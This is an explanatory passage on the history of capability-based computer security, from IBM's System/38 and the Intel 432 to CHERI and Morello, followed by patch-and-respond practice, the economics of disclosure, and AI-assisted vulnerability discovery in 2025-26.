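IBM introduced the System/38, the first major commercial capability system, in 1978 as a computer for businesses. Programs, user profiles and database parts were all objects with their own instructions, and the machine stopped any program that tried to change even one byte inside another program.

IBM also tried to solve Carla's problem with the keys. Some of the System/38's capabilities carried no rights. When a program used one, the machine checked the user's profile for that user's rights to the object. The object's owner could remove the profile entry at any time. This added an access list to a capability system and required an extra lookup.

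IBM continued the design in the AS/400, which succeeded the System/38 in 1988 and sold widely. According to lecture notes from UNSW, a program on the AS/400 can use an ordinary pointer only if its user's profile contains the matching right. The most successful capability machine therefore relied heavily on checking the user's identity, which pure capability systems avoid.

### The Intel 432

Intel began the iAPX 432 in 1975 as an attempt to put a system like Hydra on silicon, and launched it in 1981. The main processor took two chips with more than 160,000 components, and Levy's *The Intel iAPX 432* puts chip design and layout at over 100 person-years. The hardware scheduled programs, passed messages and allocated memory. Each segment had one part for data and another for capabilities, which gave programmers some of the convenience of tagging without using tags.

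To fetch one byte, the processor might have to read memory four times:

1. It read the capability, which held the rights and two table numbers.
2. It used the first number to find an object table.
3. It used the second number to find the segment's address and length in that table.
4. It read the byte.

The 432 was very slow. In 1982 a group at Berkeley found it much slower than conventional processors on small test programs. The group included David Patterson, a leading advocate of simpler processors, so it was not neutral, but other measurements gave similar results. The 432 is commonly said to have run at about a quarter of the speed of Intel's 80286 at the same clock rate.

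Edge (2025), in *CHERI with a Linux on top*, reports an engineer's view that the 432 was slow mainly because of these repeated lookups. Levy had pointed out that steps 2 and 3 cost about as much as the lookups in any computer with virtual memory, and that small caches on the chip could remember recent results. Robert Colwell, Edward Gehringer and Douglas Jensen studied the question in detail and published their analysis in 1988. They blamed much of the delay on decisions that had little to do with capabilities:

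- Intel's compiler for Ada, the language the 432 was meant for, used the expensive protected call for every procedure, even when a cheap jump would have done.
- The compiler copied whole blocks of data to a procedure instead of passing an address.
- The processor had no general registers, so it kept working values in memory.
- Instructions could start at any bit, which used up circuits that could have gone to larger caches.

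Colwell and his colleagues concluded that a few different decisions and slightly better chip technology would have made the 432 much faster. Capabilities therefore deserve little of the blame for its slowness, but Intel's ambitious design was still a problem. Intel had filled its chips with operating system functions that Plessey had left to software, which left less room for the features that made other processors fast.

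The 432 ended up in a few niche products. Intel had designed the 8086 partly as a stopgap while the 432 was delayed, and the 8086's descendants later ran most of the world's personal computers.

### Why the line declined

Slowness alone does not explain the decline of capability machines. Levy concluded in 1984 that they were probably not inherently slower than other machines. The seL4 kernel partly supports him, since it checks capabilities on every message and is nearly as fast as a commercial rival. But seL4 checks capabilities in software, only for kernel operations, and leaves ordinary memory accesses to conventional hardware. It therefore does not test the harder case, in which the machine also checks capabilities on those accesses.

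In the 1980s processor designers turned to reduced instruction set computers (RISC), which ran a few simple instructions quickly and left complicated work to compilers and operating systems. The CAP, the System/38 and the 432 all depended on microcode, which RISC designers wanted to remove. Neumann and Watson argue that this change led security researchers to microkernels, which separate programs by giving each its own range of memory addresses. They add that switching between those ranges is slow, and that programmers could no longer match protection closely to a program's structure.

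RISC and capabilities can coexist. Karger's *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (1988) applied RISC techniques to protected calls, and the later CHERI project added capabilities to a RISC processor. Digital paid for Karger's research at Cambridge while building its VAX kernel.

Existing software was probably the larger obstacle. Unix and C programs treat memory as one long row of numbered bytes, and C programmers often turn an address into a number and back again. A capability machine has to forbid turning a number into an address, because otherwise any program could forge a capability. The 432 also limited data segments to 64K bytes, so programs had to split larger arrays. Few customers would rewrite their programs to get protection they had not asked for. Plessey and IBM avoided the problem by supplying the operating system with the machine, to buyers who wanted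 a telephone exchange or a business computer and did not care how it addressed memory.

Levy expected the success or failure of object-based programming to decide the fate of capability machines. Objects did become the normal way to organise large programs, but languages such as C++ and Java provided them on ordinary processors, without the hardware protection of capability machines.

### Doubts about security

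Some security specialists also doubted that capabilities were secure enough. One worry was revocation, or taking a right back after giving it away. Levy found that only the System/38 had tried to support it, although his account of the CAP shows that a parent program there could withdraw what it had given its children. David Redell had proposed a general answer in 1974. In his scheme, Fred shares a file with Sandy by giving her a capability for a go-between that refers to the file. When he destroys the go-between, Sandy and everybody she shared the capability with lose access. The scheme requires an extra step at each use, and Fred has to set up the go-between before he shares the file.

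The other worry was mandatory policy. In 1984 Earl Boebert of Honeywell argued that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce the \*-property, Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing down:

1. An Unclassified program holds a capability to write to an Unclassified file, and stores a copy of it in Unclassified memory.
2. A Secret program reads that memory, which the rules allow, and picks up the capability.
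3. The Secret program uses it to write Secret data into the Unclassified file.

The argument holds for a machine on which any program that can read a piece of memory can also take capabilities out of it. But the Plessey 250 already had separate rights for reading data and reading capabilities. A system that gives the Secret program only the right to read data stops the attack at step 2. Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro gave this reply in 2003, and Karger's thesis had earlier described a design that combined capabilities with military labels.

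Levy wrote in 1984 that whether anyone could build a secure system with capabilities was "still an open issue", partly because it was hard to find out who had access to an object. The seL4 team's proof about how rights can spread resolves that doubt for one small kernel, though it came more than twenty years after most manufacturers had lost interest in capabilities.

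## CHERI and Morello

In 2010, researchers at SRI International and Cambridge University began a DARPA-funded project to bring capabilities back, called Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI). SRI had designed PSOS in the 1970s, and Cambridge had built the CAP computer. Most earlier capability machines had needed their own software, so CHERI's designers added capabilities to existing processor designs, kept the usual virtual memory, and tried to let C programs use capabilities with few changes.

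### From pointer to capability

A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. In an ordinary C program on a 64-bit computer it is a plain number, so nothing in it shows where the object it points to begins or ends. CHERI replaces it with a 128-bit capability. Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, in *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*, describe its parts:

| Part | Size | What it records |
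|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 bits | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds and permissions | 64 bits together | The range of memory the program may use, and whether it may read, write or execute there |
| Tag | 1 bit, stored separately | Whether the other 128 bits are a valid capability |

Programs cannot set the tag themselves. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a capability, the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working. CHERI needs one tag bit for every 128 bits of memory, or about 0.8 percent extra, compared with 3 percent on IBM's System/38.

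A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one cannot have wider bounds or more permissions. When the computer starts, the system holds a single capability for all of memory, and every other capability is derived from it.

A CHERI capability includes its bounds, so the processor can check them without the table lookups that the 432 needed. But two full 64-bit bounds plus an address made early CHERI capabilities 256 bits long. The designers halved that with a format like scientific notation, which keeps only the leading digits of large numbers. If the format kept three decimal digits, it could record a length of 512 exactly but would round 70,123 up to 70,200. Small objects therefore get exact bounds, but software must leave empty space after large ones so that the rounded bounds do not include a neighbouring object.

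### Stopping one bad read

Suppose a web server keeps a visitor's 16-byte message at addresses 1000 to 1015, and a password starts at 1016. The visitor asks for the message back but claims that it is 20 bytes long. An ordinary server that trusts the claim sends the message and the first four bytes of the password. On a CHERI computer the attempt goes like this:

1. When the server reserves space for the message, it receives a capability with address 1000, bounds from 1000 up to but not including 1016, and permission to read and write.
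2. The server copies one byte at a time and adds 1 to the address after each. The bounds stay the same.
3. After 16 bytes the address is 1016. The capability is still valid, because C programs often point just past the end of an array without reading there.
4. The server tries to read the byte at 1016. The processor finds that 1016 is out of bounds, refuses the read and traps, which means that it interrupts the program and passes control to the operating system.
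5. The operating system ends the program, unless its programmers have written code to handle the error.

The visitor learns nothing about the password but may have crashed the server. That is usually a good trade-off for a website, but a crash could be dangerous in software that flies an aircraft.

The same check would stop ANNABELLA's ninth letter from overwriting the administrator byte, as long as the name buffer had its own bounds. If the buffer and the byte are fields of one C record, the compiler normally sets the bounds around the whole record, because some C programs deliberately use a pointer to one field to reach another. The check would then allow the overwrite. Programmers can ask for tighter bounds, but some old code stops working.

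CHERI's protection does not depend on secrets. The draft specification from RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V processor design, contrasts it with defences that rely on short random numbers, which attackers may leak or guess. Arm's memory tagging is one such defence.

### Finding stale pointers

Bounds do not prevent use-after-free errors. CHERI systems can deal with these by delaying the reuse of memory:

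1. When a program releases some memory, the system puts it in quarantine and gives it to nobody.
2. Once enough has built up, the system searches the program's memory and registers for capabilities that point into the quarantined areas, and clears their tags.
3. The system then makes the memory available again.

A stale pointer may keep working until the search, but it can reach only the old object, because that object's memory has not yet been reused. After the search, any attempt to use the pointer causes a trap. A background program on the Plessey 250 did a similar job. On an ordinary computer such a search is unreliable, because a pointer looks like any other number, but CHERI's tags show which values are pointers.

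Microsoft's security staff examined the critical vulnerabilities the company repaired in 2019. According to Grisenthwaite and colleagues, the staff found that CHERI would have stopped at least two-thirds of them if the system had also searched for stale pointers and cleared memory before allocating it.

### Dividing a program into compartments

Capabilities can also limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Suppose a photo program uses a third-party library to decode image files. The program could give the library one capability to read the file and another to write the decoded picture. An attacker who took over the library through a malformed image could still corrupt the picture, but could not reach the user's passwords, because the library would hold no capability for them. The processor's program counter, which tracks the current instruction, is also a capability, and this stops the library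 from jumping to code outside its compartment.

Browsers already isolate some of their parts by running them as separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart. Switching between processes is slow, so programmers limit how often they do it. In CHERI prototypes, switching between compartments was orders of magnitude faster.

Compartments take more work than memory safety. Programmers can often get bounds checks by recompiling, but to use compartments they must decide where to divide a program and what each part needs. Grisenthwaite and colleagues call it an open question whether the gains seen in small studies will carry over to large commercial products.

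All this depends on the rule that no program can give itself more rights. Teams at Cambridge and Edinburgh proved the rule for the design of Arm's CHERI processor, working from 62,000 lines of specification in Isabelle, the proof checker used for seL4. They found three security problems before Arm manufactured the chip. Like the proofs the Orange Book required for A1, this one covers only the design and does not show that the circuits match the specification.

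### The Morello board

The first CHERI processors ran on FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips, at about 100 MHz, too slow for testing large programs. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, began working with the researchers in 2014. In 2019 the British government started Digital Security by Design, a five-year programme that helped pay for Morello, a full-speed prototype.

Arm's engineers had about 12 months, so they added capabilities to an existing processor, the Neoverse N1. The resulting chip, Morello, has four cores running at 2.5 GHz. CHERI made the cores and their caches less than 6 percent larger. The boards, which were for research and never a commercial product, came out in January 2022. Arm had delivered around 450 to about 50 institutions when Grisenthwaite and colleagues wrote about them.

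By September 2023, companies, universities and government bodies had adapted an estimated 100 million lines of open-source code to CHERI. One engineer ported a desktop environment of six million lines in three months, changing less than 0.03 percent of the code. An assessment estimated that CHERI would mitigate 73.8 percent of the desktop's vulnerabilities, but Robert Watson, who led CHERI's development at Cambridge, co-wrote it.

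### How much slower programs run

Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, measured seven programs from SPECint 2006, a standard set of tests that includes data compression and a Go-playing program. They ran the tests on an FPGA copy of Morello, so that they could also try changes to the processor. The copy ran at about 10 MHz, and even a reduced set of inputs took a week. The table gives the average extra running time compared with ordinary code:

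| Processor | Program code | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Morello as built | Full CHERI protection | 28.01% |
| Morello as built | Weaker protection for jumps | 14.97% |
| One delay removed | Weaker protection for jumps | 7.40% |
| The same, with more room for waiting writes | Weaker protection for jumps | 5.70% |
| The same | Ordinary code with 128-bit pointers and no CHERI checks | 1.8–3.0% |

Much of the 28 percent came from Morello's hurried design. A fast processor predicts where a program will jump next and starts work there early. Morello could predict the address but not the new bounds, so it often had to wait. The researchers avoided this wait by giving all code one wide set of bounds, which makes it easier for an attacker to redirect a jump. They also removed a delay that occurred because the processor held up each write of a capability until the tag was available. Newer Arm processors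 handle such writes better because memory tagging has a similar requirement.

Watson and colleagues' best estimate of the overhead on a mature processor is 1.8 to 3.0 percent, assuming that larger pointers are the main unavoidable source. This is plausible, but no processor they tested gave full protection with an overhead close to that. Their model also left some saved addresses at 64 bits, so the overhead could exceed 3.0 percent. They also omitted a C compiler and a Perl interpreter that nobody had adapted to CHERI, and both kinds of program use many pointers.

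Sun, Singer and Wang (2025), in *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, tested real boards with newer software. The three researchers, from Leeds and Glasgow, ran 20 C and C++ programs as ordinary code and with full protection, and most of them with the weaker protection for jumps as well. Some of the results, in seconds:

| Program | Ordinary code | Full protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation | 38.00 | 35.0 | −7.9% |
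| Language model generating text | 477.93 | 484.11 | +1.3% |
| Chess | 67.42 | 78.85 | +17% |
| SQLite database | 18.18 | 29.30 | +61% |
| Network simulation | 81.73 | 153.21 | +87% |
| XML conversion | 53.59 | 109.07 | +104% |
| QuickJS, which runs JavaScript | 22.51 | 59.87 | +166% |

The paper's abstract gives the worst overhead as 1.65×, which means the added time. QuickJS took about 2.7 times as long in total.

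The programs that slowed the most used many pointers. In QuickJS, the share of values read from memory that were capabilities rose from under 3 percent to 57 percent, and the program's memory use grew by over a third. Larger pointers leave less room in the caches for everything else. The language model mostly reads long rows of numbers, so it hardly slowed.

The 12 programs whose times Sun and colleagues list in full took about 32 percent longer on average, calculated the same way as the Cambridge figure of 28 percent, so the two studies agree fairly well on Morello as built. The forecast is less certain. The weaker protection for jumps cut the XML program's extra time by more than half, but SQLite's only from 61 to 55 percent, so much of SQLite's slowdown has some other cause. Processor changes like Watson and colleagues' might remove part of it, but Sun and colleagues could not make them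 on a finished chip.

Newer processors look better, though the figures come from their developers. Codasip, a company that sells processor designs, says its X730, which it designed around CHERI from the start, needs less than 5 percent more silicon and runs less than 5 percent slower. Capabilities Limited (2026), a company that develops CHERI, reported 1.02 instructions per clock cycle on an open-source RISC-V processor with CHERI and 1.09 without it, a drop of about 6 percent. The full slowdown may be slightly larger, because CHERI code may also need more instructions.

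### Fifteen teams and a defence laboratory

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gave Morello boards to 15 teams from industry and universities for up to 12 months. Each chose its own software to port, including drone flight controls, a smart camera and a Python interpreter. Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, analysed the teams' final reports and sorted what had slowed them down into six kinds of blocker:

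| Blocker | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | A drone team could not install Python software because it needed packages that nobody had ported |
| Scarce knowledge | Instructions were out of date, contradictory or spread over several sites |
| Missing tools | A debugger could not match a crash inside a compartment to the source code |
| Old assumptions in code | A build tool used pointer size to tell 32-bit machines from 64-bit ones, and 128 bits confused it |
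| Performance | A communications framework at times lost 35 percent of its throughput |
| Instability | Processors reset themselves, and faulty drivers crashed the operating system |

The teams also reported that CHERI's tools found memory errors other tools had missed, and that code quality generally improved. One team ported a library of 216,650 lines by adding 10 lines and changing 39. Faily warns that such counts are a poor measure of effort, because finding the lines to change sometimes took a long time.

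He also listed ways CHERI could introduce weaknesses. For example, compartments could leak data through objects they shared, and compilers used less protective settings by default to keep old code working. He recommended removing those defaults, at least for defence.

The trial is better evidence about effort than about security. No team set out to make its product secure, and most tested only whether the software still worked, though there were a few attempts to read or write out of bounds. Faily coded the reports himself and could not publish quotations from them. But the teams worked separately on different software, and he found no new themes after the twelfth report, so the list of blockers is probably fairly complete for Morello.

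The CHERI Alliance, an industry body that promotes the technology, published a reply by two Codasip employees, Lindsay and Shaw. *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* accepts most of the complaints but attributes them to a rushed research chip and software that was still changing. Lindsay and Shaw say that newer processors, better compilers and the Alliance's shared collection of software have dealt with many of them. They also cite an average slowdown of 3.8 percent in recent benchmarks.

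Faily disagrees with Lindsay and Shaw of Codasip about how CHERI handles stale pointers. Faily writes that CHERI does not provide temporal safety and that nobody plans to add it. Lindsay and Shaw answer that CheriBSD, the version of the FreeBSD operating system on which most teams worked, now searches for stale pointers in users' programs. The method does exist, and Faily himself mentions that it has recently become faster. But the processor only makes the search possible, and an operating system has to carry it out, so a buyer cannot assume that every CHERI product stops use-after-free errors.

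### What anyone can buy in 2026

Arm has the most influence over whether CHERI reaches phones and servers. In 2023 its chief architect, Grisenthwaite, and his colleagues wrote that Arm expected to include some form of CHERI in future designs if the trials produced compelling arguments for it. The results since then are mixed, with easy porting in many cases but large slowdowns in some. The Alliance's 2026 list of organisations making important contributions includes Apple, Google and Microsoft but not Arm. The list is incomplete, so Arm's absence is only a weak sign that it has lost interest.

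Most new work has moved to RISC-V, which anybody may extend. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* set final approval of a CHERI standard for 28 August 2025, but the *RISC-V Specification for CHERI Extensions* was still a draft in March 2026. Chip makers can build from a draft, but they risk having to change their designs and software later. Software for large processors is also unfinished. A Codasip team got a Linux kernel running in August 2025 with every pointer a capability, according to Edge, but the kernel did not yet pass all the standard tests.

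CHERI is further along in small devices. Microsoft developed CHERIoT, a version for microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside appliances, sensors and industrial equipment. These devices often run C code for many years, and many lack the memory protection that separates programs on a PC. The project released version 1.0 in November 2025. The British company SCI Semiconductor was then waiting for its first ICENI chips from the factory and planned mass production in 2026, according to CHERIoT (2025).

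Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports that by September the company had made its first devices, taken orders worth over £2 million, won £7.7 million in government contracts and raised £5 million to increase production. The state still appears to be paying much of the cost, though these are largely the company's own figures.

OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project for security chips, plans to offer CHERIoT as an option in its next design, Earl Grey 2. The current Earl Grey already ships in Chromebooks, so this could bring CHERI to a much larger market. Customers with certified software will be able to leave the feature off.

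The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) describes adoption as growing but concentrated in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. The Alliance exists to promote CHERI, so it may be too optimistic about growth, but it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. It lists too few production chips, fragmented tools, skills shortages, gaps in certification, an incomplete standard and limited commercial demand. The Dstl teams met several of the same problems, so Lindsay and Shaw's account of problems already solved looks too favourable.

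### CHERI or Rust

Some of the Dstl teams saw memory-safe languages such as Rust as a competitor to CHERI. Rust's main advantage is that it runs on processors people already own. Google could start writing Android code in Rust without waiting for a new chip, and has reported very few memory errors in that code. Rust's compiler also rejects many errors before a program ships, whereas CHERI catches them while the program runs, perhaps by crashing it.

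CHERI's main advantage is with old code. Rewriting six million lines in Rust would take far longer than the three months one engineer spent on the desktop port. Google's case for leaving old code in C is also weaker for military and industrial equipment, which may run the same software for decades and seldom receives updates. CHERI can also check the unsafe blocks in Rust programs and the C libraries they call. Carl Shaw of Codasip, who co-wrote the reply to Dstl, told a Linux conference in 2025 that CHERI and Rust can work together and that a Rust compiler for CHERI was coming.

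DARPA also funds a programme to translate C into Rust automatically, which could weaken the case for CHERI. Shaw doubted that AI tools could do this reliably for every kind of program. But each program they translate correctly would no longer need new hardware for memory safety, so even partial success would reduce the demand for CHERI.

For new software on ordinary computers, Rust is the better choice for now, because CHERI hardware is hardly available and some programs ran much slower on Morello. CHERI makes more sense for small devices with a lot of existing C code, where the manufacturer chooses both the chip and the software, much as Plessey and IBM did.

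Shaw thinks compartments are the more interesting part of CHERI, because no current language limits what each part of a program may do. Compartments could confine a malicious library even if it were written in safe Rust. He cited an analysis of serious flaws in the Linux kernel in 2022, which found that memory safety or compartments could mitigate 87 percent of them. But the Dstl teams struggled to find usable instructions for compartments, and Codasip's Linux developers had only just started working on compartments. When a conference organiser asked whether it made sense to divide up a kernel not designed for it, Shaw answered that it was "at least to some extent achievable".

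## Finding and patching flaws as the industry's standard practice

While researchers worked on kernels, proofs and capability machines, most of the software industry settled on shipping products, waiting for somebody to find the flaws, and issuing repairs. The Anderson panel had judged this practice, known as patch-and-respond, futile for multilevel security, but it needs no new hardware or language and works on software that people already use.

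### From a worm to a monthly routine

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until they were too slow to use. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 of about 60,000 machines, though this was little more than a guess. Morris's father was then chief scientist of the NSA centre that issued Orange Book ratings.

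Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and wrote repairs within days, but many sites had disconnected for safety and could not receive them. Within weeks DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center, the first computer emergency response team, which took reports of attacks and flaws and told people what to do about them.

CERT reported flaws to the manufacturer and published them only when a fix was ready. Some researchers complained that manufacturers left flaws unfixed for years because no customer knew about them. From 1993 they posted full details on a mailing list called Bugtraq, which pushed companies to act but also informed attackers. Most of the industry now follows a compromise in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and publishes after a deadline. By convention, the deadline is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days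 after a patch if one appears sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

By the late 1990s, scanning products gave the same flaw different names, so a customer with two scanners could not tell whether both had reported the same problem. In 1999 MITRE started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw a single number. The list opened with 321 entries.

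Microsoft made security a priority after the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through its products in 2001, even though it had already issued patches for the flaws they exploited. In January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff, in a memo called "Trustworthy Computing", to choose security whenever it conflicted with a new feature. Microsoft then halted most work on Windows for about two months while engineers took training and reviewed their code.

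Lipner, who had sat on the Anderson panel and cancelled Digital's VAX kernel, was by then at Microsoft, where he helped turn these reviews into the Security Development Lifecycle. Microsoft made it compulsory for its main products in 2004. Teams had to list the likely threats to a design, avoid the C routines that most often caused overflows, run automatic checkers, and pass a final review before release. Unlike the Orange Book's higher classes, it required no proof and no small kernel, so Microsoft could apply it to tens of millions of lines of code. It should reduce the number of flaws, but customers cannot learn from it which attacks a product will resist.

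Microsoft had been issuing patches whenever they were ready, which gave administrators little chance to test them. In October 2003 it began releasing them together on the second Tuesday of each month. The fixed schedule helped customers plan their updates, but it also helped attackers plan, who could study each batch to find flaws to exploit on machines that had not yet been updated.

### One flaw, from report to repair

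curl is a free program and code library that transfers files over networks. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that the world has 20 to 30 billion copies, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, described how his team handled a serious flaw that autumn:

1. Somebody reported the flaw privately.
2. The team confirmed it, wrote a repair, and rated it HIGH, a rating it had given only two other flaws since 2021.
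3. It brought the next release forward by a few weeks.
4. It arranged to warn companies that package Linux, and its own paying customers, ahead of time.
5. It scheduled the repaired version and the details of the flaw for the same morning, 14 October.

After the curl team releases a fixed version, everyone who uses curl has to install it, and the team cannot do this for them. A large American power company's scanner flagged a copy of the curl library in a Windows system folder as vulnerable, and the company asked the team to update it. Stenberg had to refuse. Thousands of Windows programs include their own copy of the library, and only the maker of the program that installed this copy could replace it safely.

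The CVE list of known flaws gained about 40,000 entries in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025. In October 2026 the security company VulnCheck found that the number of flaws discovered had doubled in a year, partly because of AI (Reuters, *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, The Indian Express).

Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, found that exploitation began on average 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, and five days after it in 2023. Reuters reported that writing an exploit used to take a professional weeks or months, and that AI models can now do it in hours. When researchers disclosed flaws in PHP, a language that much of the web runs on, the operators of some European government sites took them offline because they doubted they could patch in time.

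Installing patches takes much longer. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites two studies from a report by IBM and Red Hat. In one, serious flaws in applications took an average of 54.81 days to fix. In the other, half of the flaws in third-party components remained after 358 days. If that rate is steady, 84 percent would remain at the end of a 90-day deadline and 49 percent after a year. About 7 percent of security fixes in open-source projects have left the hole partly open, and nearly 5 percent have damaged the software.

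### Do flaws run out?

Patching makes a product safer in the long run if it noticeably reduces the number of flaws left, or if attackers would otherwise have found the flaws it fixes. Rescorla doubted both conditions in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005.

He used several years of entries from a public database to work out how old the software was when somebody found each flaw, then checked whether the rate of discovery fell over time. He could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods. This doesn't prove that it did, but he had expected a clear improvement after so much work on finding and patching flaws.

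Rescorla's other argument, which he explained on a mailing list, is that a flaw known only to an honest researcher causes no break-ins until attackers find it themselves or somebody discloses it. Suppose attacks made while a flaw is secret would do society an amount of harm S, attacks after publication do harm P because people are slow to patch, and attackers would find the flaw on their own with probability r.

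cost of disclosing = P

cost of keeping quiet = r × (S + P)

Disclosing a flaw is better than keeping it secret only if r, the chance that someone else will find it, is greater than P / (S + P). Here P is the cost of disclosure, and S is the additional cost if someone else finds a flaw that was kept secret. If P is $8 million and S is $2 million, r must exceed 80 percent. If r is only 10 percent, secrecy costs $1 million on average, compared with $8 million for disclosure. A constant rate of discovery suggests that there are very many flaws, and so a small chance that two people will find the same one.

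Readers objected at once. Whelan (2004), in *Paper announcement*, compared Rescorla to a man in a leaking ship who stops bailing because the water level has not gone down. The comparison suits a product that keeps gaining new code, but Rescorla was asking about software of a given age, which gains no new flaws. Thor Lancelot Simon made a better objection, that in his experience the flaws he found were ones other people were likely to find too. Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied this enough.

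In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter used more careful data, tracing flaws in OpenBSD back to the version that introduced them. They covered 15 versions over seven and a half years. About 61 percent of the code in the latest version dated from before the first version studied and had not changed since, and 62 percent of the reported flaws were already present at the start. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time. The decline was slow, because the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

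Ozment had estimated a faster decline a year earlier in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). He later added a note to the paper saying that the larger data set showed depletion starting later and proceeding more slowly.

Later studies reached similarly divided conclusions. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become more secure, though today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 flaws in Mozilla's software, 66 in the Apache web server and 21 in Tomcat, a related product. They found no evidence that fixes had become rarer, as they should have if flaws were running out.

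All these studies count reports, so their results, like the flaw lifetimes in Google's model, depend on how hard people were looking. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and the project then received more money and attention. By the end of 2016 it had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). Few flaws in OpenSSL were known before Heartbleed, mostly because people had put little effort into searching for them.

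Automated testing removes some of the doubt about effort, because the machines keep searching. In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds programs huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Google reported that by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. Flaws still remained in code that had been tested this way for years. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand of these projects. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades and took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

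The same model found a flaw in OpenBSD code from 1998, so the flaw was present for almost all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Their finding that old flaws were becoming rarer can still be correct for the kinds of flaws that people knew how to look for. The evidence as a whole fits a pattern in which any one search method slowly depletes the flaws it can find, and a better method seems to reveal more.

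curl's record in 2026 supports this reading. The project had used automatic checkers and random testing for years, but by November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since January. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, reported that one of them had shipped in March 2001. Only 14 of the 81 were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. On the other hand, nearly all were minor, so careful work over many years may have used up most of the serious ones.

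### What AI systems found in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. The entries found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

Ordinary users of AI were doing less well. In 2025 curl received so many invented vulnerability reports written by language models that Stenberg described the project as overwhelmed. According to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), some described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. By April, Stenberg said that the junk had stopped and that the project was receiving a growing number of really good reports, almost all made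 with AI.

That month Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. In May Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in Firefox. It had fixed 22 in an earlier version with the help of the previous model.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* questioned the count of 271 because Mozilla's official notice credited the model with only three entries on the CVE list, and inferred that many of the others were minor. The likelier explanation is that Mozilla groups flaws found by its own staff into a few large entries. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them.

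The most complete record is for open-source software, which Anthropic has been scanning itself. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026), which publishes a running count.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
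| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws waiting for repair, in the last row, is calculated by subtraction. It tripled in under six months. The true figure is lower because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many reports were still within their 90 days. Of the November reports, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals that month after it found that many reported findings were duplicates of its own.

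Echo, a software security company that analysed the May figures, said the 94 percent rate may describe only the best candidates, because the flaws sent out for checking were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic's definition of a real flaw also includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix because nobody can reach them in practice. Mythos's severity ratings were less reliable. It had rated eight of the 27 flaws that then had CVE numbers as critical, but only one kept that rating after review.

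Stenberg's team made the most useful independent check. In November Anthropic's scanning service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong, with advice that would have created a flaw | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91 percent) were real mistakes, which is close to Anthropic's own rate. But curl's developers judged only five of the 45 to be security problems, all of them minor. That figure is a little lower because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

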